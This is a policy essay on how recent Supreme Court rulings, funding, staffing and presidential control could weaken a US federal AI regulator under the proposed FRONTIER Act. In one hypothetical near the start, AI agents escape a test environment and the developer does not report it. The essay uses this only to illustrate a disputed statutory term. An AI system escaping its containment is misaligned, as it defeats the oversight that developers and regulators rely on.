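Congress could pass an AI law and still end up with a weak regulator. Recent Supreme Court decisions have limited federal agencies in several ways, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would use all of them in court. Careful wording of the law can avoid most of the legal problems, but problems with money, staff and the president's control over the office are harder to fix.

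### Who decides what the statute means

From 1984 to 2024, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administers it. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency can still try to persuade them.

The dispute was over whether a federal agency could make herring boat owners pay for monitors on board, and the statute was unclear on this. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest AI developers pay for verifiers, but the bill explicitly requires them to hire one, so the same objection would fail.

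The bill is more open to legal challenge where it leaves a term undefined. Suppose a group of AI agents escapes from a test environment and the developer doesn't report it. The under secretary calls this a "loss of control", but the developer replies that the phrase covers only models that customers use. Before 2024 a court would probably have accepted the under secretary's reading if it was reasonable, but a judge would now choose whichever reading seemed better.

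Congress can avoid this by expressly giving the agency power to define a term, a delegation that courts must respect under *Loper Bright*. The U.S. House text does so for a "substantial modification" of a model, but not for loss of control. It also gives the under secretary a fixed list of subjects to regulate, whereas the June draft let the Commerce Department issue any regulations "necessary to carry out" its transparency rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the July bill's rulemaking power "narrow". The listed powers should hold up well in court, but the office could do little about a problem outside the list.

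The bill also contains a clear drafting error. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)" of a section that has only numbered paragraphs. A judge would probably conclude that Congress meant the twelfth paragraph, which defines a frontier model, but the reference should be corrected so that nobody has to litigate it.

### Large powers need plain words

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance must point to clear permission from Congress. In 1996, for example, the FDA claimed the power to regulate tobacco under a general statute on drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that Congress had never given it that power. Congress explicitly granted that power in 2009, and the FDA has regulated cigarettes ever since.

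Taking a leading AI model off the market would certainly be a major question, but the FRONTIER Act explicitly lets the commerce secretary do it, so an emergency order should survive this objection. A court would be much less likely to accept a licensing system that the Act doesn't explicitly authorize. For example, the under secretary might use the power to set "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks to forbid any release until government testers had approved the model. A developer would argue that Congress would have said so if it had wanted to require approval.

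Bullock saw a similar weakness in the June draft, which didn't make clear what would happen to a developer that ignored its auditor's recommendations. The agency might have inferred an answer from its general rulemaking power, but he thought courts had become too skeptical of such inferences for Congress to rely on one. He wanted a "clear statutory enforcement hook". The corrective orders in Trahan's November revisions could provide it if the text explicitly lets the office order a specific fix.

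### How much Congress can hand over

The Constitution gives the power to legislate to Congress, so Congress can't let an agency make whatever AI rules it likes and must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Opponents of federal regulation hoped that the Supreme Court would tighten this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a challenge to the charges that phone companies pay to fund service in rural areas, schools and libraries. The Court upheld the statute six to three, although it let the FCC raise whatever was "sufficient" for those purposes and set no maximum.

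An AI law written with ordinary care should pass the same test. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to set the thresholds at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The Act also limits the registration fee to the cost of running the register.

The FCC case is also relevant to private verifiers. A private company calculated the phone charges, and the Court accepted this because the FCC kept the final decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier makes recommendations and only the government can impose a penalty or suspend a model. If Congress went further and barred the release of any model that a verifier had not approved, developers could argue that it had given government power to a private firm. Letting developers appeal to the under secretary would largely answer that argument.

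### Fines and juries

Many agencies used to fine companies through in-house judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), a hedge fund manager challenged a $300,000 penalty for fraud that the Securities and Exchange Commission had imposed this way, and the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury. A fine for a misleading AI safety report would look a lot like a fine for fraud, so an AI regulator that used in-house judges would risk having courts overturn its penalties.

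The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by requiring a lawsuit for every civil penalty, but the under secretary can't bring one. If the Justice Department has other priorities, the office depends on a state attorney general to sue.

Emergency orders are less vulnerable to a challenge under *Jarkesy* because they restrict a model instead of punishing the developer. But under the bill, when the government sues a developer for violating an order, the court can't reconsider whether the final order was valid. The developer would have to contest the order's validity in a separate case. A company facing penalties of $10 million a day would probably argue that a jury should hear its whole defense. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the developer raise its objections to the order in the penalty case too.

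### Making developers publish

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Courts generally let the government require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients, but they are stricter when it makes a company give an opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with hate speech and misinformation.

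A rule that developers publish how many hacking tasks a model completed would be fairly safe from legal challenge, but requiring them to publish their view of whether the model could cause a catastrophe is easier to challenge. The FRONTIER Act in effect requires developers to publish both test methods and risk assessments, because they must publish the results of assessments done under their own frameworks. A more cautious bill would have them publish the facts and send their judgments to the regulator in confidence.

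Preemption would make a defeat in court more damaging. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's preemption clause targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If a court struck down the federal disclosure duty but left that clause in place, the public could lose both the federal and the state disclosures. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws with a federal version that might not survive review. Congress could guard against this by writing the bill so that each part of the preemption ends if a court strikes down the matching federal duty.

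### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. The law said a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld that protection. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled the precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning:

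1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president.
2. Officials who use part of that power must answer to the president.
3. They answer to the president only if the president can fire them at will.
4. The commission uses executive power when it writes binding regulations, decides cases and sues companies.
5. So Congress can't protect its members from being fired.

The three dissenting justices pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removing officials and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for the Fed's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". An injunction had kept Lisa Cook, one of those governors, in her post while she challenged her removal, according to Paul, Weiss'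 *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*.

A new AI commission would have no such tradition to cite, and it would write binding rules for private companies. The president could almost certainly fire its members at will. Trump has already fired Democratic members of other agencies, including some that protect workers from discrimination and consumers from unsafe products, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported.

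Congress still has some ways to limit a president's influence over an agency. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, and a requirement that more than a simple majority agree. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. The president's party would need support from at least one opposition member, but the president can now fire both opposition members. The remaining three could not reach four votes, so the commission could not act, which would suit a president who wanted AI companies left alone.

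These voting rules therefore suit some decisions better than others. Congress might require four votes to punish a developer but let whichever members remain in office order tests and publish the results. The rules work poorly for emergency orders, which someone must be able to issue even when two seats are empty.

Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as saying that Congress may still create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, already works for Congress in this way, and the FRONTIER Act would have it report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry. Congress could put model testers in a similar office. They could publish findings that a president disliked, but they couldn't write rules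 or stop a model.

The ruling changes little for the single official in the FRONTIER Act. The Court didn't decide whether a president can directly fire an official whom a cabinet secretary appoints. But the president can fire the commerce secretary, who can fire the under secretary.

### CAISI's money and people

CAISI has only $10 million a year and has been losing staff. Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, left around July, a few months before a reported plan to move three senior officials to the White House.

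If each employee costs $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, CAISI's $10 million covers about 33 people and leaves nothing for computing power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff and a budget of roughly $950 million in 2025, and it oversees 94 power reactors. That is about $10 million per reactor, as much as CAISI has for the whole AI industry. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the commission also regulates fuel plants and radioactive materials in hospitals. A regulator with about five frontier developers to watch wouldn't need 2,800 people, but it would need far more than 33 if it had to write rules, license verifiers and judge emergencies as well as run tests.

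The House bills differ widely in what they would provide. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would make CAISI permanent enough to plan ahead, but it denies the center's director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

| | House science committee bill | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money authorized | $20 million a year | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 | None |
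| Fees | None | From verifiers and large developers, for most of the center's work | From large developers, for the register only |
| Experts hired outside normal pay rules | Up to 15 | No limit | No provision |
| Power to write rules | None | Broad, but mostly for three years | A fixed list of subjects |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years | None |

The amounts in the first row authorize spending, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill. The fees in the U.S. House of Representatives draft are more dependable because the center could spend them without another vote. If five developers split an annual cost of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of at least $3.3 billion a year, so the fee would be at most 0.6 percent of its average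 annual AI spending.

Pay is another obstacle. The normal federal scale stops just under $200,000 a year. Both CAISI bills would let the Commerce Department pay technical experts up to the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. Frontier developers often pay several times as much, but some people will take less for public work. Britain's AI Security Institute, which started in 2023 with £100 million, hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Recruitment would be harder under the June draft, since few people would leave a good job for an office that might close in three years.

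The June draft also has a confidentiality clause that would suit a voluntary testing center better than a regulator. When a company gives the center information, the clause bars any government from using it to regulate the company's related activities. A developer could argue that this covers the reports the draft requires it to submit. Limiting the clause to voluntary submissions would solve the problem.

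### An office created in one line

The FRONTIER Act creates its regulator, an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary, in a single line of its definitions. The bill doesn't set up an office around that person, authorize any money, or give any special power to hire. It also doesn't mention CAISI, so it wouldn't move the center's testers to the under secretary's staff.

Within 180 days of the bill's passage, this official would have to finish three sets of regulations. They cover the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. The official would also have to set up two confidential reporting systems. A fast schedule for the regulations might look like this:

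- 30 days for the White House to review the proposed rules
- 60 days for public comments
- 30 days to answer the comments and revise the rules
- 30 days for the White House to review the final version

That takes 150 days. The Commerce Department would have the other 30 to choose an under secretary, find staff and write the proposals.

The office would almost certainly issue its rules late, and a delay in the licensing rules would matter more than a delay in the minimum requirements. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework after a year whether or not the minimum requirements were ready. But no verifier could get a license without the licensing rules, and the duty to hire a verifier wouldn't start until one was licensed. Congress could ask for the licensing rules first and give the office more time for the rest. It could also let the office issue temporary rules that bind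 developers while the public comments on them.

The Office of AI Security in Trahan's November revisions would be a real improvement on the single line, but she announced no new money for it. If the 180-day deadline still ran from the day the bill became law, it could pass before the Senate confirmed the head of the office. The bill should specify who runs the office until then.

### Capture by the industry

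Critics of a national regulator worry that AI companies would come to control it. The risk is high because a handful of companies have most of the expertise and will want to hire the regulator's staff later. Officials who hope to work for one of these companies, such as OpenAI, have a reason to regulate it leniently.

The FRONTIER Act has independence rules for verifiers but none for the under secretary's staff, who would come under ordinary federal ethics law. That law bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own shares, and bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year after they leave. It doesn't stop them from taking a job at a developer the day after they leave. Congress could require a longer wait, though a long one would deter the technical experts the office most needs.

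A thinly staffed regulator would also depend on engineers willing to report what their employers leave out. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the whistleblower section the best-designed part of the June draft, because it covered the whole industry and employees couldn't sign their rights away. Bullock called the same section a serious defect because it protected people who reported a violation of federal law, which California law already does, but not people who reported a grave danger that broke no law. He prefers a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, that would protect both groups. The July bill has no whistleblower protection, so restoring the June section would help, and adopting Grassley's version would help more.

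Fees would give the regulator a steady income, but the companies would gain influence whenever the power to collect those fees came up for renewal. Congress renews the FDA's fees on drug companies every five years, after the agency negotiates the terms with the industry. The fee power in the June draft would expire after three years. A permanent fee set by a formula would give AI companies fewer chances to bargain.

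### Misuse and neglect

A president who can fire the head of an AI regulator can press that person to punish a critic or spare a donor. The FRONTIER Act guards against this mainly by requiring the secretary to justify an emergency order with evidence. But a technical assessment is required only if the secretary has "published methods bearing on the finding", so a secretary can avoid the assessment by not publishing any methods. Congress should require the office to publish its methods by a fixed date, so that companies can see whether it treats them equally.

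Neglect by an agency is harder to prevent. If a statute requires an agency to issue a regulation by a certain date, a court can order it to do so, provided someone with the right to sue brings a case. Courts will rarely order the agency to enforce that regulation against a particular company.

State attorneys general are a partial backup, because those who sign up for the federal reports can also sue. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case must stop, though it can resume if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could therefore file a case, settle it cheaply, and argue that the settlement had resolved the matter. Congress could prevent this by letting the state object to the settlement before a judge approved it.

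Better drafting would fix most of these legal defects, and permanent fees would solve much of the funding problem. But neither these changes nor lawsuits can make an administration want the agency to work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a detailed statute and funding that didn't depend on annual spending bills, yet in 2025 the Trump administration told its staff to stop nearly all their work, then tried to lay off about 90% of them. Lawsuits delayed the layoffs.
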